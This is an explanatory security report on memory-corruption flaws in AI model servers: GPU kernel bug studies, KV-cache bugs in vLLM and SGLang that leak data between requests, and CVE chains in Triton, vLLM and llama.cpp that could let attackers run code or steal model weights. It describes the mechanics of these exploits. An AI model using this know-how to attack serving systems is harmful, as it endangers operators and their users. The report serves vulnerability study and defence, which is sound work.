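The 78.6% figure is very weak evidence about model servers, because 540 of the 582 potential bugs are in generated solutions to KernelBench, a test of how well language models write GPU kernels. Chatterjee and colleagues describe all 1,370 kernels as production-grade, which seems generous for benchmark answers. In the set that best fits the term, KernelArmor proved 25 of 28 implementations safe, including all nine for attention and transformers, the core of a language model. That is encouraging, though 28 is a small sample.

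"Potential bug" is also a broad category. Integer overflows made up 53% of the main findings and misaligned accesses 30%. A misaligned access reads or writes several numbers at once at an address that doesn't suit the instruction. The rest included null pointers, badly formed pointers and data races, in which two threads use the same memory without coordinating. The result of a race depends on which thread goes first, and it can be wrong even when every access stays inside its buffer.

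KernelArmor gives an example input for each potential bug, but some of these inputs are extreme. One max-pooling kernel multiplies the number of images in a batch by the number of channels per image, and the product overflows at 65,536 images with 32,768 channels each. An input of that size would have more than two billion entries even if every image were a single pixel.

Kernels can avoid these bugs with little loss of speed. In another experiment, a coding agent tried to write the fastest kernels it could for 11 tasks, with seven attempts at each. Only 12 of the 77 final kernels were provably safe without KernelArmor's feedback, compared with all 77 when the agent had it. The kernels written with feedback were only about 1% slower on average. None of the bugs in the kernels written without feedback appeared at the array sizes used in the benchmark, so the usual tests would have missed them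 all.

A proof from KernelArmor depends on the assumptions that NVIDIA's libraries work correctly and that the server launches the kernel only with inputs that meet the stated conditions.

### Bugs that ordinary tests miss

*Chasing Elusive Memory Bugs in GPU Programs* (Ghosh, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) presents SCuBA, a tool that looks for out-of-bounds accesses that happen only with certain inputs. SCuBA analyzes the source code, without running it, to determine how the host code calculates the size of each buffer and how the kernel calculates positions in it. A solver then searches for any input that would put a position past the end of the buffer.

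SCuBA found 30 previously unreported bugs in six programs, and Compute Sanitizer missed all of them because the test inputs never triggered them. The paper's total of 45 missed bugs includes 15 that the researchers planted. In a program that factorizes matrices, the bug appears only when the matrix size isn't a multiple of 16. Another program reads a neighbouring node's ID from a graph file and uses it as an array index without checking it.

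All six programs came from benchmark suites and do jobs such as simulating fluids and processing graphs. In *CuFuzz*, Singh (2026) reported 122 vulnerabilities, also in benchmark programs, after converting GPU programs into CPU programs so that ordinary fuzzing tools could test them. These results show that GPU memory bugs are common and easy to miss, but they don't establish whether an inference kernel has one.

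*An Empirical Study of Issues in GPU Kernel Libraries for LLM Systems* (Gao, Bi and colleagues, 2026) examines 300 resolved problem reports from seven libraries, including FlashAttention, FlashInfer and CUTLASS, which vLLM and similar model servers use directly or indirectly.

Only seven of the 300 reports involved improper memory access, another four incorrect indexing, and five errors in coordinating threads. About 60% of the problems came from compilers, installation or incompatible software and hardware. Gao and colleagues sampled problems that users had noticed and developers had explained, so their study would tend to miss silent memory errors. They also didn't assess whether an attacker could exploit any of the bugs.

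### Who sets the values that trigger a bug

A kernel can have a serious bug that no request can reach, because the host code checks or chooses the kernel's inputs first. In *Hunting CUDA Bugs at Scale with cuFuzz*, Ibn Ziad and Kozyrakis (2026) measured how much this matters by fuzzing nine whole open-source programs, then 22 of the kernels separately. (Their cuFuzz is a different tool from Singh's CuFuzz.)

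Testing the kernels separately produced 16 false alarms, from inputs that the host code would never have passed on, and missed eight of the 14 real bugs on the GPU side. One real bug started when a program requested more GPU memory than was available. The host code didn't detect the failure and launched the kernel with an invalid address. A count of faulty kernels is therefore a poor guide to how many bugs an outsider can reach, and it can be too high or too low.

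In a language-model server, several parties determine the values that reach a kernel:

| Value | Who normally sets it |
|---|---|
| Stride, padding and other settings of an operation | The model's designer |
| Number and size of attention heads, size of the vocabulary | The model's designer |
| Number format, cache block size, limits on length and batch size | The operator |
| Length of the prompt, size and number of images | The sender, within the operator's limits |
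| Number of tokens in one step on the GPU | The scheduler, based on everyone's requests |
| Token integers | The sender, through the text |
| Shape and values of ready-made embeddings | The sender, if the server accepts them |

A tensor's shape is its size in each dimension, and different people can control different dimensions. A typical tensor inside a language model has one row per token and one column for each number that represents the token. Someone sending a prompt can add rows by making it longer, but the model fixes the number of columns.

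This makes many integer overflows hard to reach. An array with 8,192 columns needs 262,144 rows before its number of entries passes the 32-bit limit. A server can also split a long prompt into chunks and process them in separate steps, so the operator's limit on tokens per step matters more than the prompt's length. Arrays with more numbers per token overflow with fewer tokens.

Someone who can only send prompts probably can't trigger most of the GPU-Fuzz bugs. The bugs are in operations such as convolution, pooling and padding, which are more common in image models than in the text part of a language model. The known examples also require extreme settings that the model's designer would have to choose. An image model might calculate some padding from the size of the user's image, but a server that limits image sizes would keep that padding small.

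Customers who upload their own models to a company that runs them, however, can choose an unusual stride or output size. A bug that might be harmless on a chatbot server could therefore be a real problem on a model-hosting service.

Prompt length is the most obvious way for a sender to reach a kernel bug. Gao and colleagues describe one such bug in xFormers, a library from Meta. An attention kernel stored the number of remaining tokens in a signed 16-bit integer, which can't go above 32,767. Longer sequences made the number overflow, and the kernel produced invalid results. The developers fixed this in 2023. A long enough prompt could have triggered the bug on a server that ran the faulty version and accepted prompts of that length. But the reported effect was a useless answer, with no sign that the sender could control memory.

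Another bug in the study affected FlashInfer's sampler, the code that picks the next token. The sampler sometimes returned token IDs that weren't in the vocabulary, because it used one variable for both the input and the output of an NVIDIA library function that required separate ones. This happened only with certain CUDA software, so it depended more on the operator's setup than on the contents of a request.

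Image files give the sender much more control. Ibn Ziad and Kozyrakis fuzzed nvTIFF, nvJPEG and nvJPEG2000, three NVIDIA libraries that decode images on the GPU. They altered the bytes of image files and found 16 bugs, including six out-of-bounds writes in GPU kernels. NVIDIA has fixed all 16.

This is the best evidence that a file from a stranger could corrupt GPU memory, but the researchers tested the libraries using NVIDIA's sample programs and didn't attack a server or try to take control. A server that decodes images on the CPU never runs these kernels. Operators who use the GPU decoders should update them, because decoders have to accept whatever bytes users send.

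### Bugs that requests trigger in vLLM and SGLang

Requests already cause some GPU kernels to read and write the wrong data in real serving software. Cheong, Kim and colleagues (*KVGuard*, 2026) studied the KV cache in vLLM and SGLang, another popular open-source server. They collected 29 past bugs from the two projects, found eight new ones, and reproduced all 37 by running the servers on suitable workloads.

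The cache's blocks are all in one large buffer. The host code must track which request is using each block, and many of the bugs start in that tracking. If the block table contains an outdated entry, the kernel may read or write another request's block.

In one SGLang bug, the server kept a block from a first request in case later requests started with the same words, but mistakenly marked it as free. A second request received the block and overwrote it. When a third request started with the same words as the first, the kernel used the second request's data to answer it.

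vLLM adds empty rows to a batch to bring it up to a fixed size. In one bug, these rows still pointed to memory blocks that belonged to real requests, and the kernel wrote to those blocks. Cheong and colleagues counted 276 such accesses in each test run, and 30 of the 64 answers differed from those of the corrected version. Most of the older bugs had no visible effect in the tests, which helps explain why they went unnoticed.

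Many of the bugs occur only when the operator has turned on particular features, such as speculative decoding, in which the server guesses several tokens ahead and then checks them. Ordinary requests can then be enough to trigger a bug, though an attacker might find it hard to get the timing right or to choose whose data is affected.

These bugs are serious for privacy and answer quality but much less useful for stealing a model, because a wrong entry in the block table still leads to a block inside the cache's buffer, and the weights and the GPU's code are outside it. Cheong and colleagues didn't report a hijack or try to extract another user's text. One of their eight new bugs left a request waiting forever and wasn't a bad memory access.

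Compute Sanitizer can't detect these mistakes because it treats the whole cache as a single buffer. KVGuard records which requests may use each block and whether the server has filled it. On a 14-billion-parameter model, this tracking made each output token take 3.0% longer in vLLM and 7.4% longer in SGLang. The slowdown was much worse for small models, and the researchers recommend KVGuard mainly for testing. They have proposed fixes for all eight new bugs.

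### From a memory error to control of the GPU

Even if a request can trigger an out-of-bounds write, the sender may not be able to exploit it. An integer overflow, for example, can produce an address very far from the right buffer, and if the program has no memory there, the GPU stops the kernel. The silent bugs in PyTorch show that some bad writes land in memory the program can use, but the sender would still have to direct them to something worth overwriting.

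Whether a bug is exploitable also depends on the value it writes. In the 2024 attack, the planted bug copied the user's data directly over a return address. Most kernels write the result of a calculation, such as an average of several pixels, so the user controls the value only indirectly. Guo and colleagues also found that NVIDIA's main deep-learning libraries rarely keep return addresses where an overflow could reach them.

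Li and colleagues point out that an out-of-bounds write to global memory could change a kernel's instructions, which GPUs leave writable, so an attacker wouldn't need to overwrite a return address or function pointer. They didn't test this with any of their 13 bugs.

Sabotage requires less, since a stray write that happens to hit the weights can damage a model without any hijack.

Out-of-bounds reads also differ in whether they leak data. *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* (2025) describes a test in which 64 threads read an array of 48 numbers in shared memory. The threads that read past the end received zeros on Ampere, Hopper and Blackwell GPUs, so nothing leaked, and the program didn't crash. An out-of-bounds read from global memory could return real data, but an attacker would still need the server to include that data in its answer.

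Given the image decoders and the cache bugs, it seems quite likely that some model server has a GPU memory bug that a request can trigger. It is much less clear that any server has one that leads to a hijack. The strongest public evidence would be a CVE for a remote request that corrupts memory inside a serving system's GPU kernel, but none of these studies checked CVE records for one. Researchers have, however, published memory-corruption flaws in the host code of several widely used model servers.

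## NVIDIA Triton Inference Server: memory corruption in host code, 2025

In 2025, researchers found several memory-corruption flaws in the released code of Triton Inference Server, NVIDIA's open-source model server. All of the flaws were in code that runs on the CPU. One team used a chain of flaws to run its own code on a Triton server.

### How Triton passes data between processes

Triton runs models from many frameworks, including PyTorch, ONNX and NVIDIA's TensorRT, according to NVIDIA's documentation. The server receives requests over the network and passes each one to a backend, the component that runs a particular kind of model. NVIDIA now calls the product Dynamo-Triton and offers Dynamo alongside it for language models, though Triton can serve language models too.

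Triton's Python backend runs models written in Python. *Breaking NVIDIA Triton*, by the cloud security company Wiz, explains that several other backends depend on it, so a server may use it even if the operator chose a different one. For example, the vLLM backend is a Python script that runs on top of the Python backend, according to NVIDIA's *Python-based Backends*.

The Python backend handles each request in C++, while a separate process, called the stub, loads and runs the model's Python code. The two processes exchange data through shared memory, a region of the machine's ordinary memory that both can read and write (not the small on-chip GPU memory of the same name). This is fast because one process can leave a large array in place for the other to read. On its SageMaker service, AWS lets the region take up to half of a machine's memory.

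Besides arrays, the region contains the messages that the two processes send each other and some of the pointers they use to find data, so someone who can write to the region may be able to make the C++ code read or write in the wrong place.

On Linux, a program can open a shared memory region if it knows the region's name and has permission. Triton gave its private region a long, unique name and relied on outsiders not knowing it.

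A client on the same machine can also create its own shared-memory region, register the region's name with Triton, and have Triton read inputs from it and write outputs to it, as NVIDIA's *Shared-Memory Extension* describes. This avoids sending large arrays over a network connection.

### The chain that Wiz disclosed

Wiz found a way to use that client feature to attack the Python backend. It disclosed the attack chain on August 4, 2025, the day NVIDIA released a fix.

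The attack started with a request too large for the backend's shared memory region. Triton returned an error message that included the region's private name. This leak is CVE-2025-23320, which Tenable's *CVE-2025-23320* attributes to a request exceeding the shared memory limit.

The attacker could then register the leaked name as if it belonged to a client's own region. Triton accepted the name because it didn't check who owned the region. After that, the attacker could use ordinary inference requests to read and write the backend's private memory.

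Wiz outlined how an attacker could get from there to control of the server but withheld the rest. The attacker could change pointers in the region so that the backend accessed memory outside it, or forge messages between the two processes.

Memory corruption occurred only in this last stage, when the C++ code used attacker-written values without checking them. The two earlier mistakes were an error message that revealed too much and a missing ownership check, and a programmer can make both in a memory-safe language.

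The other two CVEs in the chain are memory errors in the Python backend. MITRE's *CVE-2025-23319* (2025) describes an out-of-bounds write that a request can trigger, with a severity score of 8.1 out of 10. CVE-2025-23334 is an out-of-bounds read, and BeyondMachines' *Vulnerability chain in NVIDIA Triton Inference Server enables complete AI server takeover* lists its score as 5.9. Wiz didn't say exactly where each error fits in the chain.

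The attacker didn't need an account, but the server had to run a version older than 25.07 and use the Python backend. The attacker also had to reach the interfaces for registering shared memory and for inference. NVIDIA rated the complexity of exploiting the out-of-bounds write as high.

Many users of an AI service probably can't reach Triton that directly. If a company puts its own application in front of Triton, a chat user controls the prompt but not which Triton interfaces the application calls. NVIDIA's *Secure Deployment Considerations* recommends placing Triton behind a secure proxy or gateway and running it with as few privileges as possible. It also makes whoever deploys the server ultimately responsible for security.

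An operator can usually block remote users from the shared-memory interface without disrupting legitimate use, because those users can't create a shared-memory region on the server and so have no legitimate reason to register one. Blocking them would have broken the exploit chain even on an unpatched server.

Wiz reported the flaws on May 15, 2025, and NVIDIA acknowledged the report the next day. The fix came almost three months later and required operators to update both the server and the Python backend to version 25.07.

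That release may not have closed every way into the shared region. On September 16, NVIDIA disclosed in another bulletin a flaw that let an attacker corrupt memory by "identifying and accessing" the region the Python backend used. This time, NVIDIA listed only denial of service as a possible result. The UAE Cyber Security Council gave 25.08 as the fixed version for that bulletin.

### What contestants showed at Pwn2Own

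Wiz didn't publish a demonstration of its full chain, so better evidence that outsiders could take over Triton comes from Pwn2Own Berlin. Pwn2Own is a contest that pays researchers for working attacks on software, and its organizer, the Zero Day Initiative, passes the flaws to the vendors. The May 2025 Berlin contest was the first with an AI category. Winning in that category required a team to run code of its choice on the target, according to Trend Micro's *Pwn2Own Berlin Zero Days nicht nur für KI*.

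Childs (2025) reports in *Pwn2Own Berlin 2025* that Ho Xuan Ninh and Tri Dang of Qrious Secure won $30,000 on the contest's second day for taking over Triton with a chain of four bugs. Theirs was the only full win against Triton. Four other teams had working attacks but received $15,000 each because they used bugs that NVIDIA already knew about and hadn't yet patched. STAR Labs ran out of time on the last day. Childs's daily results add up to seven attempts, including one by Wiz, although Trend Micro later counted nine.

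Wiz's attempt failed on May 15, the same day Wiz reported its chain to NVIDIA. Childs says only that the team couldn't get its exploit working in the time allowed. The exploit may have been the chain Wiz later published, but the results don't identify the bugs it used.

The winners' chain seems to have had much in common with Wiz's. Three advisories from August 2025 credit Ho and Dang with finding flaws in how Triton handles shared memory and messages between processes. One of them, Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) NVIDIA Triton Inference Server IPC Push Out-Of-Bounds Write Remote Code Execution* (2025), covers CVE-2025-23318 (scored 8.1), in which a crafted message could make Triton write past the end of a buffer. The Zero Day Initiative also published an advisory on CVE-2025-23333 (scored 5.9), an out-of-bounds read in a function that loads data from shared memory.

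The remaining Zero Day Initiative advisory concerns an error message that reveals sensitive information. A Vulners database entry with the same title, *(Pwn2Own) NVIDIA Triton Inference Server SharedMemoryManager Error Message Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025), links it to CVE-2025-23320 and gives it a score of 7.5. Wiz's chain began with this leak, so two teams apparently found it independently.

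According to all three advisories, an attacker could combine the flaw with others to run code as root, the account with full rights over the operating system. The advisories don't list the four bugs in the winning chain. Memory corruption was very likely part of that chain, because the out-of-bounds write is the obvious way to get from a leaked name to running code.

If so, the contest showed that memory corruption can be used to hijack a host running real serving software, which the GPU experiments with planted bugs did not show. The published results don't include the contest server's configuration, so they don't show how many production servers the same chain would have worked on.

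At least one other team, FuzzingLabs, broke into Triton without corrupting memory, using a bug NVIDIA already knew about. Its later conference talk, *Breaking AI Inference Systems* (Ventuzelo and Benazzouz, 2025), describes how Triton put a model's name into a system command without checking it. An attacker who could ask Triton to load a model could therefore choose a name that made the server run a command. NVIDIA fixed the flaw, CVE-2025-23316, in September 2025. Its severity score was 9.8.

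Such a command injection is easier to exploit than memory corruption because the attacker doesn't have to find addresses or get past ASLR. FuzzingLabs said its attack worked reliably on the first try. Childs doesn't describe the bugs used by the other three teams with known flaws, so it would be wrong to count all five working attacks as memory corruption.

NVIDIA's own audit explains the number of duplicate bugs. Ventuzelo and Benazzouz say that NVIDIA assigned four engineers to audit Triton and another of its products when the contest targets became public, and that the engineers found more than 20 bugs. NVIDIA published 17 Triton CVEs in August 2025 and five more in September.

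### The stack overflow that only crashed the server

*Uncovering memory corruption in NVIDIA Triton (as a new hire)* (2025), from the security company Trail of Bits, describes how an automated tool flagged risky uses of stack memory in Triton's HTTP code. The discoverer was in their first month at the company and was practising with code-analysis tools. NVIDIA gave the flaw one of the highest severity scores in the August batch, but nobody has publicly used it to take over a server.

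When a request arrived, Triton made a list of the separate pieces holding its data and put the list on the stack, which has limited space. An ordinary request is usually held in one piece, so the engineer at first thought the flaw was mostly theoretical.

HTTP, however, lets a sender split a request into many small parts. Triton made its list large enough to hold all the entries, so a request with many parts could make the list too big for the stack. In the default configuration, a single request of about 3 MB was enough to crash the server.

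An attacker could reach this code more easily than the shared-memory interface, because Triton ran it to handle ordinary inference requests and requests to list the available models. Most deployments let clients send these requests, and Triton didn't require authentication by default. At least some of the faulty code had been in Triton for more than five years.

The engineer then tried to use the crash to take control of the server. A test program sent many variations, recorded where the server crashed and restarted it each time. Some crashes gave the sender partial control over memory, but the engineer didn't find a way to run code.

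NVIDIA assigned two identifiers, CVE-2025-23310 and CVE-2025-23311, and scored both 9.8. NVIDIA's *Security Bulletin* (2025) lists remote code execution as a possible result of each. Trail of Bits called this realistic, citing Wiz's work. But Wiz chained different flaws, so its work is weak evidence that anyone could exploit these two.

CISA's assessment of CVE-2025-23311, reproduced in the vulnerability database GCVE (2025), rates the technical impact as only "partial". That rating fits the published experiments better than the score does. One engineer tried and failed to hijack the server, but a more experienced exploit developer might succeed.

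NVIDIA fixed the flaws by moving the list from the stack to the heap, which has much more room, and making the server return an error if it can't reserve enough memory. It also added tests to catch similar mistakes.

All the flaws in the following table affect versions before 25.07.

| CVE | Flaw | Score | What researchers showed in public |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-23310 and CVE-2025-23311 | Stack overflow in HTTP code | 9.8 | A crash |
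| CVE-2025-23318 | Out-of-bounds write while handling messages | 8.1 | Probably part of the winning Pwn2Own chain |
| CVE-2025-23319 | Out-of-bounds write in the Python backend | 8.1 | An outline of the attack |
| CVE-2025-23320 | Error message that reveals the region's name | 7.5 | The leaked name; probably part of the winning chain |
| CVE-2025-23333 | Out-of-bounds read from shared memory | 5.9 | Possibly part of the winning chain |
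| CVE-2025-23334 | Out-of-bounds read in the Python backend | 5.9 | An outline of the attack |

The scores are a poor guide to how far attackers got. The out-of-bounds writes score lower than the stack overflows because NVIDIA considered them harder to exploit, yet one of them probably helped a team take over the server. Each score also covers only one flaw, while attackers can combine several. CVE-2025-23320 reveals only a name, but Wiz needed that name for the rest of its chain.

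### Whether anyone stole a model

These attacks exploited flaws on the host side and did not corrupt a GPU kernel. The stack overflow was in the code that receives HTTP requests, and the shared region that Wiz abused was in ordinary host memory. Triton's interface for registering GPU memory contained the same stack overflow, but that bug was also in the HTTP code. The GPU's missing protections and HMM therefore made no difference.

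Wiz listed model theft first among the possible consequences. Kovacs repeated the warning in *SecurityWeek* under the headline *Nvidia Triton Vulnerabilities Pose Big Risk to AI Models*. But Wiz wrote that the chain "could" let an attacker take over the server and that a takeover "can lead to" theft. It didn't report copying a model or publish a demonstration of the takeover.

The Pwn2Own winners took over a server, but the contest required them only to run code. Neither the results nor the advisories mention a copied model.

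Access to the shared region wouldn't normally be enough to steal a model's weights, which would usually stay in the memory of the process that runs the model. The region carries inputs, outputs and control messages, so reading it might expose other users' data. To steal the weights, an attacker would need the full takeover. It is reasonable to infer that the takeover would make theft possible, because code running as root can normally read the model files and the memory of the processes that use them.

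### Known attacks and the flaws of 2026

There is no public evidence that criminals or spies used the 2025 flaws. In the MITRE record for CVE-2025-23319, CISA lists no known exploitation. It judged that the attack would be hard to automate but would give a successful attacker total control. CISA made this assessment on August 6, 2025, two days after the patch, so it doesn't cover any later attacks on unpatched servers.

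Researchers have continued to find memory errors in Triton. In November 2025, NVIDIA disclosed another stack overflow, which an attacker could trigger with extra-large payloads. Most of the memory errors disclosed in 2026 have the same stated result, a server that stops working:

- CVE-2026-24173, from April, is an integer overflow that lets a malformed request crash the server. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-24173* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives a score of 7.5.
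- CVE-2026-24210, from May, is another integer overflow. An attacker needs no account to exploit it, according to stack.watch's *CVE-2026-24210* (2026).
- CVE-2026-24266, from July, is a use-after-free, in which a program keeps using memory that it has already released. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-24266* (2026) gives it 5.9.
- CVE-2026-47477, also from July, is a stack buffer overflow with a score of 7.5, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-47477* (2026).

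Two flaws from May 2026 look more serious, each scoring 8.0. Both are in Triton's backend for DALI, an NVIDIA library that prepares images and video for models. MITRE's *CVE-2026-24213* (2026) describes an out-of-bounds read, and MITRE's *CVE-2026-24214* (2026) an integer overflow. NVIDIA says either might lead to code execution but doesn't explain how an out-of-bounds read would do that, though a program can go badly wrong if it reads a stray value and uses it as an address.

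To exploit the DALI flaws, an attacker would need some existing privileges and an action by another user, so an anonymous request wouldn't be enough. CISA listed no known exploitation of either flaw when they became public. It is unclear from the records whether the faulty code runs on the CPU or the GPU. NVIDIA fixed both flaws in version 26.03.

Some other serious flaws from 2026 don't involve memory corruption. MITRE's *CVE-2026-24207* (2026) describes a way around Triton's authentication that might lead to code execution. In August, NVIDIA fixed several path traversal flaws, which let an attacker reach files outside the folder a program is meant to use. AhnLab's *NVIDIA (Triton Inference Server) Product Security Update Recommendation for August 2026* (2026) lists two that could lead to code execution.

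The August fixes came in version 26.06. Three weeks later, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *NVIDIA security advisory (AV26-900)* (2026) listed that version as vulnerable too, so operators who had just updated Triton had to update again.

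## vLLM and llama.cpp: crafted tensors and media files, 2024 to 2026

The Triton chains relied on an interface that few users of an AI service can reach. Two flaws in vLLM were easier for users to reach, one in the endpoint that completes prompts and the other in the code that opens users' videos. llama.cpp, another popular open-source program for running language models, has had a series of memory errors in a component that accepts raw tensors over the network. As with Triton, these errors were in the host process.

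### Prompt embeddings in vLLM

vLLM normally receives a prompt as text. Its Completions API, through which a client sends a prompt and gets back a continuation, can also take prompt embeddings, which are arrays of numbers that the client has prepared in place of tokens. The client packs the array into a string of bytes, a step known as serialization, and vLLM unpacks it with PyTorch.

PyTorch can store a tensor in dense form, which holds every number in order, or in sparse form, which holds only some of the numbers with their positions and treats the rest as zeros. To make a sparse tensor dense when it has a stated length of 1,000 and a 7 at position 600, PyTorch reserves space for 1,000 numbers, fills it with zeros and writes the 7 at position 600. If the sender claims that the 7 belongs at position 5,000, PyTorch writes it outside the reserved space unless the program checks the position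 first.

PyTorch has such a check, but it has been off by default since version 2.8.0. vLLM didn't turn the check on before converting a user's tensor, according to OSV's *GHSA-mrw7-hf4f-83pf* (2025), an entry in a database of open-source software flaws. A malformed tensor could therefore cause an out-of-bounds write. Omri Fainaro and Bary Levy of the AXION Security Research Team found the flaw, CVE-2025-62164, which became public on November 20, 2025. It affects vLLM 0.10.2 and 0.11.0, and version 0.11.1 fixes it.

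vLLM's developers had taken some precautions. They used a restricted loading mode, which is meant to stop serialized data from running Python code as it loads, and they accepted only tensors in certain number formats. Neither precaution covered the positions inside a sparse tensor. A reviewer who knew an older version of PyTorch could reasonably have thought the code was safe.

GitLab's *CVE-2025-62164* (2025) classes the flaw partly as a "write-what-where condition", meaning an attacker may be able to choose both what is written and where. That is much more control than a typical GPU kernel bug offers, but the attacker would still need to find something worth overwriting and get past ASLR. The advisory from vLLM's developers lists a crash as the main result and code execution only as a possibility. It confirms memory corruption but doesn't demonstrate a hijack.

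The flaw's severity score is 8.8 out of 10. An attacker needs access to the API but no special rights. If a company accepted only text through its own application, its users couldn't reach the flaw because they couldn't submit embeddings.

The faulty code, in the part of vLLM that handles incoming requests, unpacks the tensor into CPU memory. A hijack would therefore probably start in the API server, which doesn't load the weights.

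### A video link that could take over the server

vLLM's developers disclosed CVE-2026-22778 on February 2, 2026. It allowed an attacker to run commands on the server by sending a link to a crafted video. The attack combines two flaws, neither of which is in the model or in GPU code.

The first flaw leaks a memory address. vLLM opens images with PIL, a common Python library. When PIL can't identify a file, its error message describes the object it tried to open, including the object's location in memory. The message is harmless on a developer's own screen, but vLLM sent it to the client.

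NVD's *CVE-2026-22778 Detail*, the US government's record of the flaw, estimates that the leak cuts the guesses needed to defeat ASLR from 4 billion to about eight. That removes about 29 of the 32 bits of randomness. Because a wrong guess will usually crash the process, this reduction makes an otherwise impractical attack practical if the server restarts after each crash.

The second flaw is a heap overflow in the JPEG 2000 decoder of FFmpeg, a widely used collection of audio and video software written mostly in C. JPEG 2000 is an image format that can also encode the frames of a video.

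Video formats often store brightness and colour separately. A file can store colour at half the resolution in each direction, so each colour channel needs only a quarter as much space as the brightness channel. A JPEG 2000 file can also contain a table that says which channel is which. OX Security's *Millions of AI Servers at Risk* explains that FFmpeg used this table without checking that each channel would fit in its assigned buffer. A crafted file could therefore make the decoder write brightness data into a colour buffer and overflow into neighbouring memory. If the overflow overwrites a function pointer, an attacker can hijack the program's control flow.

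vLLM's developers hadn't written the decoder. vLLM uses a library called OpenCV to read videos, and OpenCV's package includes its own copy of FFmpeg 5.1. An operator who updated the operating system's FFmpeg would still have had the faulty version inside OpenCV.

The FFmpeg overflow had been public for almost five months when vLLM published its advisory. According to Wiz's *CVE-2025-9951*, the flaw was reported on August 4, 2025, and became public on September 8. Google assigned its identifier, and the official record, MITRE's *Remote code execution via Heap Buffer Overflow in FFmpeg JPEG2000*, includes a CISA assessment from September 10. CISA noted that a proof of concept existed and that a successful attacker could gain total control, but judged the attack hard to automate. CISA assessed only the FFmpeg flaw, not its combination with the vLLM leak that made it easier to exploit.

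This is the clearest published case of an input that can hijack a model server through a library unrelated to the model. The server decodes the video before passing it to the model, so the attack would work the same way with any weights.

### Which vLLM servers the video flaw exposed

The flaw has a severity score of 9.8 and affects vLLM from version 0.8.3 until 0.14.1, which fixed it. An attacker doesn't need an account on a default installation, because vLLM requires a login only if the operator sets one up. Even setting an API key didn't prevent the attack, according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026).

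The exploit works only if the server is running a model that accepts video from users. The number of exposed servers was probably far smaller than the "millions" in OX Security's headline. The figure OX Security gives is more than 3 million downloads of vLLM a month, but automated systems download the same package repeatedly, and many vLLM servers run text-only models.

Some companies received the flaw through other products. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22778* lists three of its AI products, including its inference server, as possibly affected. Red Hat had no workaround that met its standards for ease of use and stability. OX Security advised operators who couldn't update to turn off video models in production. Running media decoders in an isolated process would also limit the damage from future flaws of this kind.

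Orca Security wrote after the disclosure that nobody had publicly confirmed an attack, but that a detailed technical account was already available. The advisory lists arbitrary command execution, which would amount to a host hijack, as the result of the chain rather than just a possibility, as it was for prompt embeddings. OX Security listed data theft as a possible consequence, but neither it nor Red Hat reported that anyone had copied a model.

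In their first fix, vLLM's developers updated OpenCV to remove the overflow and added a function that removes memory addresses from error messages. But NVD's *CVE-2026-54236 Detail* describes parts of the server that sent errors to clients without calling this function, including the interface that imitates Anthropic's API and the code that streams answers. OSV's *CVE-2026-54236* (2026) dates this second flaw to June 22, 2026 and scores it 5.3. The developers fixed it in version 0.23.1rc0.

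Installing 0.14.1 protected an operator from the original chain, because an attacker could no longer combine the leak with that overflow. The leak would still have weakened ASLR against any other memory bug in the same process, so its score of 5.3 probably understates its value to a skilled attacker.

### llama.cpp's tensor server

llama.cpp is written in C and C++, and many people use it to run language models on their own computers. If a model is too big for one machine, they can spread the work over several with an optional component called the RPC server. RPC stands for remote procedure call, in which one program asks another to run a function over a network. The main machine sends tensors and instructions to the helper machines, which reserve memory, do the calculations and return the results.

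The RPC server has had serious memory flaws since at least 2024. The table's scores come from two versions of the scoring system, so small differences between them mean little.

| CVE | Published | Error | Fixed in build | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-42477 | August 2024 | Out-of-bounds read | b3561 | 5.3 |
| CVE-2024-42478 | August 2024 | Read from any address | b3561 | 5.3 |
| CVE-2024-42479 | August 2024 | Write to any address | b3561 | 10.0 |
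| CVE-2026-34159 | April 2026 | Read from and write to any address | b8492 | 9.8 |
| CVE-2026-39909 | August 2026 | Use-after-free | b8585 | 9.2 |
| CVE-2026-137567 | November 2026 | Out-of-bounds write | b12658 | 9.8 |

In 2024, messages describing a tensor to the server included a pointer to the tensor's data, which the server used without checking that it was valid. A client could exploit this to write to an address of its choice, according to Exploit Intel's *CVE-2024-42479* (2024), which gives the flaw the maximum score. The same pointer also let a client read from any address, according to Exploit Intel's *CVE-2024-42478* (2024). An unchecked field for the tensor's type could also make the server read past the end of a buffer and leak data, as Exploit Intel's *CVE-2024-42477* (2024) explains.

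The two read flaws score only 5.3 because the scorers rated the loss of confidentiality as low. But someone who wants to copy a model could find it more useful to read any address than to write to one.

By 2026, the server had bounds checks, but it skipped them when a message gave zero as the tensor's buffer. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-34159 Detail*, this flaw let anyone who could connect to the server read and write its memory. The server also gives clients the addresses of its buffers, which defeats ASLR, and NVD lists remote code execution as the result of combining the two. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-34159* (2026) dates the disclosure to April 1.

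The August flaw involved a feature that lets the server store a calculation and run it again later. If a client freed the memory that the calculation used and then requested a rerun, the server reused memory that might by then hold other data. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-39909* (2026) rates this attack as more complex than the April one but lists the same possible result, full remote code execution.

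Two days later, Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-78147* (2026) argued that the April fix had been too narrow because it made the server reject a missing buffer but left other fields in the same kind of message unchecked. The original report on the project's GitHub page had closed automatically because nobody had responded to it.

The most recent flaw, CVE-2026-137567, resembles the April one. The server skipped a bounds check when a client asked it to copy data into a tensor with no elements, so the copy could write elsewhere in memory. The security company VulnCheck disclosed the flaw on November 26, 2026, two days after the fix came out, and credited Min P. Hong of SEWORKS with finding it, according to *Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers* (Faisal, 2026). It affects builds b11450 to b12657. The first of those is much newer than the builds that fixed the earlier flaws,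 so a later code change must have introduced this one.

According to VulnCheck's advisory, exploiting the flaw results in a crash or remote code execution. ThreatRoundup's *CVE-2026-137567* (2026) found no public exploit code and no sign that attackers had used the flaw. Faisal also cites an independent analysis that counted this as the third critical flaw in the RPC server in about five weeks, so more will probably be found.

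### Why a tensor service differs from a chat interface

A chatbot user supplies text, and the server decides how much memory to reserve, where to put the data and what calculations to run, though the user can influence these choices.

A client of llama.cpp's RPC server tells it how large a tensor is, what type it has, which operation to perform and where the result should go. The main machine needs this control to run a model across several others. But a stranger who connects to the server gets the same control, and a single missing check can be enough to expose the server's memory.

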